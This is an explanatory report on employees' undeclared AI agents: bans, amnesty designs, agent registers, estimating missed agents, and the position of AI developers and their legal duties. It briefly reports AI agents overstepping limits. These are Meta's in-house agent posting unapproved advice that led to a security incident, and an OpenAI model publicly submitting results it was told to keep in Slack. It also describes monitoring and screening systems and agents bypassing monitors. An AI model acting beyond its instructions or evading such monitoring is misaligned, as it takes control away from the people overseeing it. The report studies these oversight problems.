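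Wired also described a more open exchange at the technology firm Valere. As Attack of the Fanboy retells it, an employee brought up OpenClaw, the company banned it, and staff later tried it in a supervised test. Valere was as strict as Meta about ordinary use, but it knew that someone wanted the tool and could learn from the test what the software did. The employee had an easier conversation than someone who has already installed an agent, because asking is less risky than confessing. The test probably also gave colleagues more reason to ask about other tools than a ban alone would have.

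In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) describes the notices, citing anonymous people who had seen them. Some notices required only advance approval. Several organizations, however, had to tell their superiors if they had already installed OpenClaw, so that someone could check the software and possibly remove it. This combines a ban with a duty to declare, but The Star mentions no promise of leniency. An employee who came forward could expect an inspection and might lose the agent, so employees had little reason to obey unless they thought someone would check.

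None of these accounts gives the number of OpenClaw users before and after a ban. The closest figure, quoted on longform.social, is from the security company Token, which found in a week of analysis that 22% of its customers had employees actively using the tool. That is a share of companies, so a firm with one user counts as much as a firm with 500, and there is no later figure to compare it with. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reports that use kept growing despite the warnings, but gives no numbers.

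In a Software AG survey of 6,000 knowledge workers, half used AI tools that their employer had not approved, and 46% said they would continue even if their employer banned them outright. Almassian (2025), in *Why Smart Companies Are Granting AI Immunity to Their Employees*, took this as a sign that bans don't work. But the other 54% might stop or hesitate, which would be a large effect. It is also easier to say in a survey that you would defy a ban than to defy one at work.

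A ban's effect is hard to measure because staff can move their agents to places the employer can't see. The security company Kaspersky points out in *OpenClaw threats* that staff who can't install OpenClaw on a work machine may still have it on a personal device. Suppose a company's scan finds 200 agents before a ban and 60 after it, a fall of 70%. If 80 of the missing 140 have moved to personal accounts, the ban has removed only 60 agents, and the company can no longer find the other 80.

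Companies have often followed a ban with an approved alternative. In spring 2023 Samsung Electronics temporarily banned ChatGPT and similar chatbots on company devices after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. It warned that violations could lead to dismissal, and later that year it presented its own language model. By June 2026 Naver and Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services affiliate, were expanding their use of Anthropic's Claude, according to the Korean business newspaper Edaily. Digital Today reported that Kakao kept OpenClaw off its work devices but connected it to PlayMCP, Kakao's platform where developers register and test tools for agents. A company can reasonably support a product for outside developers while keeping it away from its own data, though its engineers may struggle to take that distinction seriously.

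*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) describes a semiconductor manufacturer whose leaders encouraged staff to use AI before providing a platform for it. A security analysis then found 1,500 or 1,600 different AI tools in use. The executive responsible reversed the usual order, deciding to build internal platforms first and forbid unapproved tools afterwards. This seems sensible, because staff who lose a tool then already have a replacement. But Pereira and colleagues mainly studied successful AI projects, and they don't report how many of the tools fell out of use.

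Even a well-enforced ban on one product leaves the risk from other agents. In March 2026 Meta confirmed that an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw had posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) reports, citing The Information, that another employee followed the advice and caused a security incident in which staff gained access to sensitive company and customer information. A list of banned products would not have helped, because the agent was Meta's own.

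### Amnesties without published results

Consultants and compliance writers have proposed several amnesties for unapproved AI, typically lasting 30 days. Compliance Podcast Network's *The 30-Day Shadow-AI Amnesty* describes one of the more detailed designs. Employees fill in a short form stating what each tool is, who owns it, where they use it, what data it touches, which decisions it may influence and what controls exist. The compliance team then sorts the answers by risk, looking first at uses that affect employees, customers or regulated decisions, involve confidential data, or run without human review. All the answers go into a permanent register.

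This amnesty design is American, and part of its purpose is to give a company evidence of compliance to show prosecutors. Under US Department of Justice guidance, prosecutors judging a corporate compliance program consider whether the company identifies new risks and whether staff feel able to report problems. A company that has held an amnesty can point to a record of both. It has that record even if the amnesty finds very few tools, so it could be satisfied with such a result.

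Among other advocates of amnesties, Almassian recommends quick approval for popular tools and places where teams can try new ones under supervision. Business Age suggests using the amnesty to learn where staff need training. *The Shadow AI Audit*, a guide from the site State of AI, advises the chief executive to announce an "AI Discovery Window" and avoid the word "audit", which implies wrongdoing. The guide also recommends an anonymous survey, which may bring more candid answers, but the security team wouldn't know whom to contact about a reported agent.

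Two of the proposals include success rates. State of AI's *The Shadow AI Audit* claims that organizations running amnesties report voluntary disclosure rates of 60% to 70%, but it names none of them. To calculate such a rate, an organization would have to know how many people had something to disclose, and organizations hold amnesties because they don't know this. The consultant Armbruster advertises a 94% response rate for a form used by one unnamed client. A response rate is the share of people who returned the form, including any who listed ChatGPT but left out an agent that reads the sales team's email.

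A Fortune commentary describes an unnamed insurance company that discovered 27 unauthorized tools and chose not to shut down at least some of the work they supported. The commentary's author has a company that does AI detection. EPC Group, a consultancy that offers a similar 30-day program, describes its own audit figures as directional findings from client work.

None of these advocates names an organization that has published how many tools its staff declared, and there is no outcome data on AI amnesties yet. They may still work, since records from tax and environmental enforcement give some reason to expect that leniency brings in disclosures, mostly when people also expect a search. But nobody knows what share of undeclared agents a typical AI amnesty reveals.

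An employer could fill this gap fairly cheaply by offering the amnesty in half its departments, chosen at random, and simply asking staff in the others to register their agents. It would then run the same scan in both groups. If employees had already declared 40% of the agents found in the amnesty departments and 15% of those found in the others, the amnesty probably increased disclosure. Staff in the other departments might hear about the amnesty from colleagues and declare agents because of it, so the true effect might be larger than the measured difference.

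### What an agent register contains

The register should let someone who has never met an agent's owner decide whether to switch the agent off, so each entry needs more than a product name. The owner knows some of the necessary facts, and others are in company systems.

| What the register records | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|
| The owner, and who takes over if the owner leaves | The declaration |
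| The purpose, and the people who rely on the results | The declaration |
| Accounts, permissions and access keys | Account records, which the owner helps to interpret |
| What starts the agent, and how often it runs | The declaration, with a check against logs |
| Scripts, automations and other tools it has created | A scan, then a conversation with the owner |
| Approval, conditions and the date of the next review | The security team |

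A declaration can begin with just a name, a contact and a rough purpose. The security team creates a provisional entry, checks what the agent can access, and asks the owner about anything surprising. If the scan finds an undeclared agent, the team creates the same kind of entry but leaves the purpose blank until someone has spoken to the agent's user.

The employer also has to decide what counts as one agent. The IRS faced a similar problem with an AI system that helped select tax returns for audit. It had developed the system for research audits, and two other units later used it to choose returns for ordinary audits. The IRS kept all three uses in one entry because they had similar goals. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued for separate entries, since the risks and the taxpayers affected could differ. Separate entries are also better for agents,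 because one program can do both harmless and risky jobs.

### US federal inventories as a test of compulsory declaration

Registers of AI use can be incomplete or inaccurate even when declaration is compulsory. An executive order of December 2020 required US federal agencies to publish lists of their uses of AI, and Congress later made this a legal requirement. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the lists for fiscal year 2022, only 5 of 20 agencies had given comprehensive information about each use. The other 15 had some incomplete or inaccurate data.

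The lists have grown quickly since then. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). But some of the growth came from changes in what was reported. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, more than a quarter of the government's increase, after it began to include research and development projects that it had previously left out. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its actual use had changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). A sudden rise in an employer's own register may likewise reflect broader reporting rather than more use.

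The IRS reported 10 uses of AI in August 2022. GAO later identified 43 others that had begun before that date but did not enter the internal inventory until 2023 or later, which suggests that the first list captured about 19% of uses (10 of 53). The IRS did not necessarily break the rules in every case, because definitions changed and agencies could leave some uses off the public list. Some delays were very long, however. The IRS began work on a system to identify possible insider threats among users of its computers in November 2022, but did not add it to the inventory until June 2025.

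By then the inventory had 126 active uses, but GAO found that it still omitted several AI tools from contractors that criminal investigators used. The officials responsible knew that the IRS had a process for overseeing AI but not that it covered tools from contractors. Other officials did not know that ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities for the IRS, used AI. Officials at the Small Business Administration believed between 2021 and 2023 that they had no AI uses to report, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*. The agency published its first inventory in March 2026, two months after that year's deadline, as FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports.

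Most of these officials had little to fear from declaring AI that their agencies had chosen and paid for. They left things out largely because they misunderstood the rule or did not recognize the technology. The criminal investigators also worried about revealing their methods to people outside law enforcement. A company could therefore promise an amnesty that every employee believed and still miss a large share of its agents.

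A register entry can be too incomplete to be useful. GAO found that 62 entries in the IRS inventory each had at least one problem, such as a missing purpose or status. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses federal agencies deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about managing their risks. Staff cuts made the problem worse at the IRS, which suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 and began to accept partial entries. Its officials said they preferred a partial entry to none, while GAO wanted them to require the most important fields from the start. During an amnesty, the officials' approach makes more sense, because a long form gives a hesitant employee another reason to delay disclosure. The security team can ask for the missing details before it makes the agent's approval permanent.

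### Estimating what a declaration round and a scan both missed

An employer that has collected declarations and run a scan can use the overlap between the two to estimate how many agents both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch carry the mark.

Suppose staff declare 120 agents, a scan finds 150, and 60 are on both lists. The scan has found half of the declared agents. If it is equally good at finding undeclared ones, the 150 agents it found are half of the total, which must be 300. The general formula multiplies the two lists and divides by the overlap:

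*N* = 120 × 150 ÷ 60 = 300

The employer knows about 120 + 150 − 60 = 210 agents, so about 90 remain unseen.

| | Scan found it | Scan missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff declared it | 60 | 60 |
| Staff did not declare it | 90 | About 90 |

With lists of this size, the 95% interval for the true total is about 260 to 340, accounting only for chance. The larger uncertainty comes from assuming that whether an agent is declared is unrelated to how easily a scan can find it.

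Agents that go undeclared are probably also more likely to escape the scan. An employee who wants to keep an agent secret won't declare it and may also run it from a personal account that the scan can't reach. If the company has another 100 agents like this, they appear on neither list, so the formula still gives 300. The true total is then 400, and the employer has missed 190 agents while believing it has missed 90.

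Declarations and searches can both miss the same AI use even when nobody is hiding it. IRS procurement officials explained that a keyword search of contracts might fail because the documents may describe the result the agency wants without mentioning AI. The same omission can keep an official from realizing that a service uses AI, and so from declaring it. Similarly, an analyst who thinks of her agent as a script won't declare it, and a scanner that recognizes only commercial products won't find it.

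The estimate depends heavily on how well the scan finds undeclared agents. It found 90 of them in the example, so a lower success rate means that there must be more:

| Share of undeclared agents that the scan finds | Agents on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 270 |
| 50%, the same as for declared agents | 90 | 300 |
| 33% | 180 | 390 |
| 25% | 270 | 480 |

The employer can find out which row is closest to the truth by thoroughly checking a random sample of staff. If the check turns up 12 undeclared agents and the scan had found only 4 of them, the third row is the best guess. Twelve agents are too few for much precision, but they are reason enough not to rely on the figure of 300.

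Some mistakes push the estimate up instead. An employee may declare an agent as "invoice helper" when the scan lists it as a Python program on a certain laptop. If the security team fails to match 20 of the 60 pairs, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 450. The overlap also shrinks if staff hear that the scan will register laptop agents automatically and declare only the others. False alarms in the scan raise the estimate too, because staff can't declare agents that don't exist.

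The employer should close the declaration round before anyone sees the scan results. If the scan displays a notice and employees then declare the agents named in it, the overlap grows and the estimate becomes too low. Both steps should be carried out within a few weeks so that few agents appear or disappear in between. The employer can also estimate laptop and cloud agents separately and add the results, provided that each group has a reasonable overlap, since an overlap of only three agents would make an estimate almost meaningless.

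### Designing a disclosure scheme

The scope has to be clear to people who don't think of themselves as using an agent. Both the IRS inventory and hospital incident reports missed cases because people didn't realize they should report them. Examples should help more than a definition, so the announcement could mention a script that calls a language model, a nightly automation in an approved assistant, an AI feature from a supplier, and anything else that acts on company accounts without someone approving each step. The full amnesty should cover only agents that existed before the announcement.

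Employers should put the promise of protection in writing and make it narrow enough to keep. EPC Group advises companies to cover policy breaches that employees disclose during the window, but not separate violations of the law. An employer can't bind a regulator, a client or the police. It may also have to report what an employee discloses, because European data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator after it learns of a personal data breach that could put people at risk. An employee who is told "no consequences" and later has to give a statement to a regulator will feel misled, as will colleagues who hear about it.

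Excluding serious harm from an amnesty is reasonable, but it gives someone whose agent has already leaked customer records a reason to delete the logs, and she is the person the employer most needs to hear from. The EPA's policy excluded serious harm, and most of what companies reported was paperwork violations. It would be better to distinguish careless from deliberate conduct. The employer could withhold protection from people who meant to cause harm or who carried on after being told to stop, and offer everyone else a reduced penalty even if the result was bad. High permissions alone should never disqualify an agent. The American evidence on pollution laws also favors moderate terms.

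Reports should go to a small security team or an outside firm. Under the Chinese notices, reports went to superiors, who are most able to hold them against someone later. Pilots report to NASA instead of the FAA for a similar reason. Keeping managers out of the process should also limit the disclosure penalty. The security team will sometimes need a manager's help to judge whether an agent's work is necessary, but it can usually ask about the task without explaining how it learned of the agent.

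Employees also need a quick decision about whether they can keep the agent. Pereira and colleagues describe burned-out doctors who adopted software that writes up conversations with patients because their hospitals took too long to evaluate it. Slow approval also drove many of the workers in Okta's survey to unapproved tools. The employer could grant a declared agent temporary permission with reduced access, then decide within two or three weeks. Earlier work can make later decisions easier. A bank in the same collection spent years building a system, which later AI projects could reuse, that removes customers' names and account numbers before sending text to an outside model. A company that expects 200 declarations should probably prepare its standard contracts and access settings before it invites them.

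The amnesty needs an end date and a scan soon afterwards, and agents that staff could have declared but didn't should be treated differently from those they declared. Even a modest penalty for not declaring gives staff a reason to come forward, if managers impose it. Almassian recommends regular audits that "focus on learning rather than punishing". This may suit an employee who missed the announcement, but applying it to everyone removes the advantage of coming forward. In countries where employers have to inform or consult staff about monitoring, they need to do so before the amnesty opens, or the scan will come too late to influence anyone.

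### Fairness to staff who followed the rules

Some employees will object that an amnesty rewards people for breaking the rules. For example, an accountant might ask for an agent in January, get no answer, and spend the spring reconciling invoices by hand. Meanwhile, her colleague installs one without asking, finishes early every day and earns a good review. If the company forgives him and approves his agent in June, she has a legitimate complaint and may not ask next time.

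The complaint is much stronger when the colleague had received a clear refusal than when the rules were confusing. At the semiconductor manufacturer, for example, leaders told staff to use AI before providing any platform, so the people who used it were hardly defying the company.

Refusing to hold an amnesty wouldn't help the accountant, though. Her colleague would keep his agent and his advantage, and the company would go on judging her work against his. An amnesty at least lets her have the same tool. The employer can make the amnesty fairer to her by handling requests from people who asked properly before it considers declared agents, and by reopening requests it turned down. It can also require something of the colleague in return, such as documenting the agent, replacing its access keys and deleting company data from the outside provider. The back taxes and penalties in the IRS's offshore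 programs similarly made the leniency easier to defend to people who had paid on time.

Employees whom the company punished before the amnesty have a separate grievance, and PagerDuty's survey suggests there may be many of them. An employee who received a warning in April for something the company forgives in June is worse off only because she was caught early. The company could review such cases and withdraw the warnings that the amnesty would have prevented. This small gesture would give other staff some evidence that the promise is real.

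## AI developers' own staff and their agents

Companies that develop AI employ many people who can write an agent in an afternoon, and some of them can run it on a model that nobody outside the company has used. Agents also do much of the ordinary work at these companies. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Earlier that year, The Decoder put Claude's share of the code entering Anthropic's production codebase at over 80%. That share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The two 2026 figures may cover different code, because Anthropic's leaders had already estimated the earlier share at over 90% with scripts and experiments included.

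Claude's part in research is smaller but has grown quickly. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. People and AI worked together on more than 90% of the research, and Claude did not work fully autonomously on any part that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were running on the company's main internal platform at a time.

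An undeclared agent is harder to notice at an AI developer, where a program that calls a language model all night looks like everyone else's work. On an accountant's laptop at an insurance firm, the same program would be unusual enough to ask about. Listing each of 30,000 agents separately in a register would be of little use, since many of them may exist only for a single task. A developer would probably do better to register the people and programs that launch agents, with the permissions each can pass on.

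### What a risk assessment can miss

A developer can only assess the risk from staff AI use that it knows about. Anthropic screens every action that agents on its main platform try to take. In August it screened more than a billion actions and blocked more than 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000.

Suppose that staff also ran agents elsewhere in the company without screening, and that these took 10 million actions a month, about 1% as many. If they behaved like the agents on the platform, the number of actions that screening would have stopped is:

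10,000,000 ÷ 47,000 ≈ 213

Those 213 actions would go ahead, and the company's statistics would not include them. Many might be harmless, since a cautious screen also stops acceptable actions. But agents outside the platform could also be riskier than average, for example if their owners had moved them to avoid the screen's interruptions. The 10 million figure is invented, and Anthropic's published figures don't show whether any such agents exist.

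Anthropic plans to let people from several outside organizations check its practices from inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises them access to systems and data comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. These evaluators could catch a misleading report, but they could still miss an agent that the internal teams don't know about, unless their job includes looking for such agents.

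### Staff who want a competitor's tools

When engineers at an AI developer use another company's coding agent, their employer faces a commercial conflict in addition to the usual risks of shadow AI. The other company may be a rival, a supplier and an investment at the same time.

Google requires its engineers to get approval for outside coding tools, but it has allowed some engineers at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, to use Claude. The exception shows that some people who could use Google's own models wanted a rival's. It might also make the rule harder to defend to other Google engineers, who can see that the company considers Claude safe enough for some of their colleagues.

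Amazon's dispute with its engineers is better documented. In November 2025 its leaders recommended Kiro, the company's own coding tool, to staff. They wrote in a memo that Amazon would keep supporting the tools already in use but did not plan to support more from other companies, according to Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*. TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026) reports that teams needed formal approval to use Claude Code for production code, and that roughly 1,500 employees backed a call on an internal forum for Amazon to adopt it. Some of the complaints were about selling Claude Code, which Amazon offered through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models. One employee pointed out that customers would ask why they should trust a tool that Amazon had not approved for its own staff.

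In May 2026 Amazon relented and made Claude Code available, with OpenAI's Codex to follow a week later. Teams could previously apply for approval to use at least Claude Code, so the earlier rules were looser than the "ban" that Orosz (2026) describes in *The Pulse*. An Amazon spokesperson said that 83% of the company's engineers were using Kiro, the recommended tool, but demand for Claude could still have been strong, since engineers who use one tool may also want another.

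The 1,500 employees asked for the tool openly, so Amazon could learn from the petition how much demand there was, but not how many people were using the tool without approval. An employer could easily use this kind of petition as an early warning, because a refusal gives everyone who signed a reason to look for another way, whether or not any of them do. The settlement also helps Amazon see what its staff are doing. Both tools run on Bedrock, so the company should have records of use that it would lack if engineers had personal accounts with Anthropic or OpenAI.

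Spending records are one of the places where an auditor would look for an undeclared agent, but they help only if someone reads them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reported that Amazon spent $1.8 million on Claude for a coding project, more than $360,000 a month, without noticing for nearly five months. Nobody appears to have hidden anything.

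Microsoft did the opposite of Amazon and withdrew licenses for outside coding tools some of its engineers had been using. Companies usually pay for licenses because staff want them, so the withdrawal probably left some demand unmet. It also meant that an engineer who kept working the same way on a personal account would have gone from approved to unapproved use, though it is unknown whether any did.

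Meta strictly limits how engineers in its applied AI engineering division use Claude Code and Codex, according to internal guidelines reviewed by The Information. Its reason would not apply at most companies, because Meta was trying to replace these expensive tools with its own and worried that engineers would rely on them too heavily to build the replacements. In one memo, Meta told teams to pause some tasks because the outside models' output could get into its training data, which might lead to "serious escalations with partner companies". Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and AI companies commonly forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

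Most employers fear that an unapproved tool will leak company data. Meta also had to worry that an outside agent's output would end up in its training data. If an engineer at a bank discloses using an outside coding agent, the security team can cancel its access and have little else to do. At Meta, someone would also need to know which files the agent wrote, when it wrote them and whether they went into a training dataset. The engineer may be the only person who knows, and she may hesitate to say because her answer could be evidence that Meta broke a contract. Meta can promise not to punish her, but it can't promise that Anthropic or OpenAI will overlook a breach.

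These reports describe rules, complaints and policy changes, but none describes engineers secretly using a forbidden coding tool. The closest case is Meta's warning about OpenClaw, which shows that at least one executive anticipated that staff would install it.

### In-house models outside monitored channels

Staff can also run their own company's models in ways that nobody has registered or monitored. The product is approved and the employee may be allowed to use it, so a search for unapproved software would not detect this use.

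OpenAI's experience with an unreleased model shows why it matters to keep staff use of agents in known channels. OpenAI had given some staff limited, monitored access to the model, which could work by itself for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It then restored limited access. In replays of a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

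In one incident, staff asked the model to work on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. They told it to post its results only in Slack, the company's internal chat, but it also submitted them to the contest's public page. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen and used the method. If a register had existed, the agent's owner could have made an honest but incorrect entry such as "posts results to Slack".

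OpenAI could pause the model because it knew where people were using it. A researcher who had started a copy through an unlisted route might have kept it running through the pause, perhaps without hearing about the problem. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any unlisted use, so this is an inference from how a pause works.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published at the end of October, describes the company's wider monitoring. The first layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal calculations for signs of trouble. Next come a language model reviewer, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and, finally, people who respond. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also audits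 current internal traffic to test the system. Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes an earlier outside review, which found that the system's coverage was incomplete as it stood in July.

This system looks for misbehaving models, not for who runs each agent and why. If an engineer sets up an agent to copy experimental results into a private spreadsheet every night, and it does exactly what she asked, a misalignment monitor would have nothing to flag, even if it read every step. The agent's activity would appear in the traffic record, but nobody responsible for oversight would have been told about it. To turn monitoring into an inventory, the company would have to group the traffic by owner and task, then ask the owners about the tasks it doesn't recognize.

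OpenAI has also committed to publishing examples of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior over the previous six months. Such reports may help staff elsewhere recognize a problem in their own agents. But they cover what models did, so they would not include an undeclared agent that behaved well.

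No AI developer is known to have published a count of the undeclared agents its own staff use. Anthropic's figure of 30,000 is a count of agents on a platform the company monitors. To publish a count of undeclared agents, a developer would have to search outside its normal channels and reveal how many it had missed, which few companies would want to do.

#### Claude Code's undercover mode

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code and blamed a packaging mistake. The leak led to some confusion about hidden agents at the company after readers found a feature called "undercover mode", which was for Anthropic employees working on public software projects. Its instructions to Claude were to leave out internal code names and not to mention that an AI had contributed.

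The feature hid AI authorship from people outside the company. Anthropic had built it into its own tool, so it is not evidence that employees were hiding agents from Anthropic. Outside programmers may reasonably object to receiving unlabeled AI contributions. The feature also shows that an auditor can't rely on labels in public code to find where agents were used.

### When staff gain by using more AI

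Employees at technology companies can also have a reason to exaggerate their AI use. In 2025 a Microsoft executive told managers to consider AI use when evaluating staff, and Meta announced that it would assess employees' "AI-driven impact" from 2026.

In October 2026, Amazon's senior engineers sent a memo to all the company's software engineers, which Terkowitz (2026) made public in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. They acknowledged that the company had in some cases measured the adoption of AI tools and the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. They called such metrics "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters, and warned that using them as targets could encourage "tokenmaxxing", or running up AI use for its own sake. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to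 stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* attributes a motive to engineers more bluntly than the memo did.

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that Amazon's guidance still asks engineers to embrace AI, but also to recognize when it doesn't help. According to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, the revised description of the engineer's role puts results for customers ahead of the amount of AI use. In the memo, Amazon also partly defends the metrics, because it found that they correlated well with the outcomes it cares about. That correlation may weaken once engineers know their token use is being counted, since they can double it far more easily than they can double the value of their work.

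Rewarding AI use may help an employer find out about the agents its staff use. If only use on the company's platform counts toward a performance review, an engineer has a reason to move her agent there from a personal account, and the company can then see it. But she also has a reason to create useless agents or to list one agent as five.

Padding can spoil an estimate of how many agents the company has missed. In the earlier example, staff declared 120 agents, a scan found 150, and 60 were on both lists, which gave a total of 300. Now suppose that 40 of the 120 declarations were for agents that someone had set up for show and never ran, so the scan could not find them. Without these, the estimate is:

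80 × 150 ÷ 60 = 200

The company would think it had 100 more agents than it does and might spend months looking for them. A developer that rewards AI use should therefore check a few declared agents to see whether they have done any work.

### Legal duties and reporting channels

AI developers have legal duties over internal use that most other employers don't have. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this risk in terms of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

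The framework must cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives the office another reasonable schedule.

SB 53 doesn't require a company to count its agents or keep a register of them, so a developer could send an honest quarterly summary that omits agents it doesn't know about. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. It is an open question how hard a developer must look for undeclared agents for its ignorance to count as reasonable.

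This puts the company in much the same position as the firms in Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, which hesitated to investigate themselves because an investigation produces evidence. A developer that runs an amnesty may learn that its last summary was incomplete or that a team broke the published framework, and will then have more to correct than if it had never asked. The good-faith exception should reduce this fear, but a state that wanted developers to search could also be more lenient about agents that a company finds and reports itself than about those discovered after an incident.

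SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous way to report such concerns and give monthly updates to the person who raised them.

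Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many of the engineers likely to run undeclared agents. The law also protects people who report a danger or a violation of the law, and an engineer who admits to running her own unapproved coding agent is usually reporting neither. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it too concerns suspected violations of law. An engineer who admits to breaking company policy must therefore rely mainly on whatever her employer has promised.

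Suppose a company promises in its framework to monitor every agent running on its most capable models, and a safety researcher there discovers a team whose agents bypass the monitor. She may be able to report this as a violation of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If so, a specific promise gives staff more protection than a vague one, which may tempt a cautious legal department to keep the promise vague.

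The European Union relies partly on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories agree to decide whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead with developing, releasing or using a model, and to protect the model against insiders as well as outside attackers. They must also inform staff every year about their whistleblower policy. The code's signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use.

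Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of violations of the Act. But the code may not cover all internal use. The Act's duties are mainly for models that a company places on the EU market, so it is less clear whether they apply to a model that only the developer's own staff use. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out, although the Act still applies to Meta.

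Some developers had reporting channels before these laws. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, provided for anonymous reports by staff who believed the company was not following the policy. OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline the same year. These channels suit reports about a colleague or an executive but are less suitable for declaring one's own agent, since a register needs the owner's name.

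A developer could use the same office for both purposes but give people who declare their own agents a separate form and a written promise. Otherwise, an engineer with a harmless script might hesitate to use a channel she associates with catastrophic risk and retaliation.

### Applying the earlier evidence to an AI developer

None of the studies or records of self-reporting tested an amnesty for undeclared agents at an AI developer, so applying their findings to one requires inference. Embarrassment is probably a smaller obstacle at AI developers than elsewhere. The code-review experiment at Microsoft found no detectable penalty for using AI among engineers who nearly all used it themselves. Engineers at AI developers are likewise unlikely to think less of a colleague for using an agent, though they may think less of one who ignored the safety rules.

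Losing the agent could matter much more. Take the earlier worked example, with its penalty of 100 for being caught, but suppose that a researcher at an AI developer would suffer no embarrassment and values her agent at 60 instead of 30, because it runs on an unreleased model that she can't get anywhere else. If the company takes away every declared agent, an amnesty will persuade her only if the chance of detection is at least:

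60 ÷ (100 + 60) ≈ 0.38

In the original example, the chance needed was about 0.31. But if she can keep using the same model through a monitored channel, and loses only 5 from the inconvenience, a chance of about 0.03 is enough. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a developer should put more effort into making the monitored channel pleasant to use than into reassuring staff that nobody will laugh at them.

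OpenAI seems to have met this problem after it restored access to its long-running model. It deliberately made the first version of the new safeguards conservative, and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done in a session, which should make their declarations more accurate.

The chance of detecting an unsanctioned agent depends on whose model it uses. When staff use the company's own models, every request normally goes to servers that the company controls. The company can require each request to carry a named person's credentials and look for requests that don't fit any known project. An ordinary employer can't monitor requests this way when the model runs in a provider's cloud. If an engineer pays for a competitor's model and uses it on her own laptop, the company can see no more than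 an ordinary employer could. She may also be better than most employees elsewhere at writing an agent that leaves little trace.

An AI developer can already see agents that run on its own models, so it could rely more on audit for those and more on disclosure for outside tools. It would mostly ask the owners of the agents it sees to explain them. To get staff to disclose outside tools, it would have to offer something in return, such as a quick decision on approval or a company account, as Amazon eventually did with Claude Code and Codex. Engineers whose outside tools may have affected training data need an especially early chance to come forward, before the company trains another model on the same files.

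Disclosure terms should probably be stricter for unreleased models than for unapproved coding assistants. An engineer who copied an unreleased model to a machine outside the company's controls could have exposed it to theft, and promising in advance to overlook this might make others less careful. But the company needs to hear about the copy immediately, so it should make clear that an engineer who reports it within hours will be treated much more leniently than one who waits.

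AI developers are also well placed to measure how many additional tools an agent creates unasked, a rate that Canale and Soulis had to guess. A company with thousands of agents on one monitored platform could take a much larger sample than most employers could. Those employers could then use the result to decide how often to ask their staff for new declarations.
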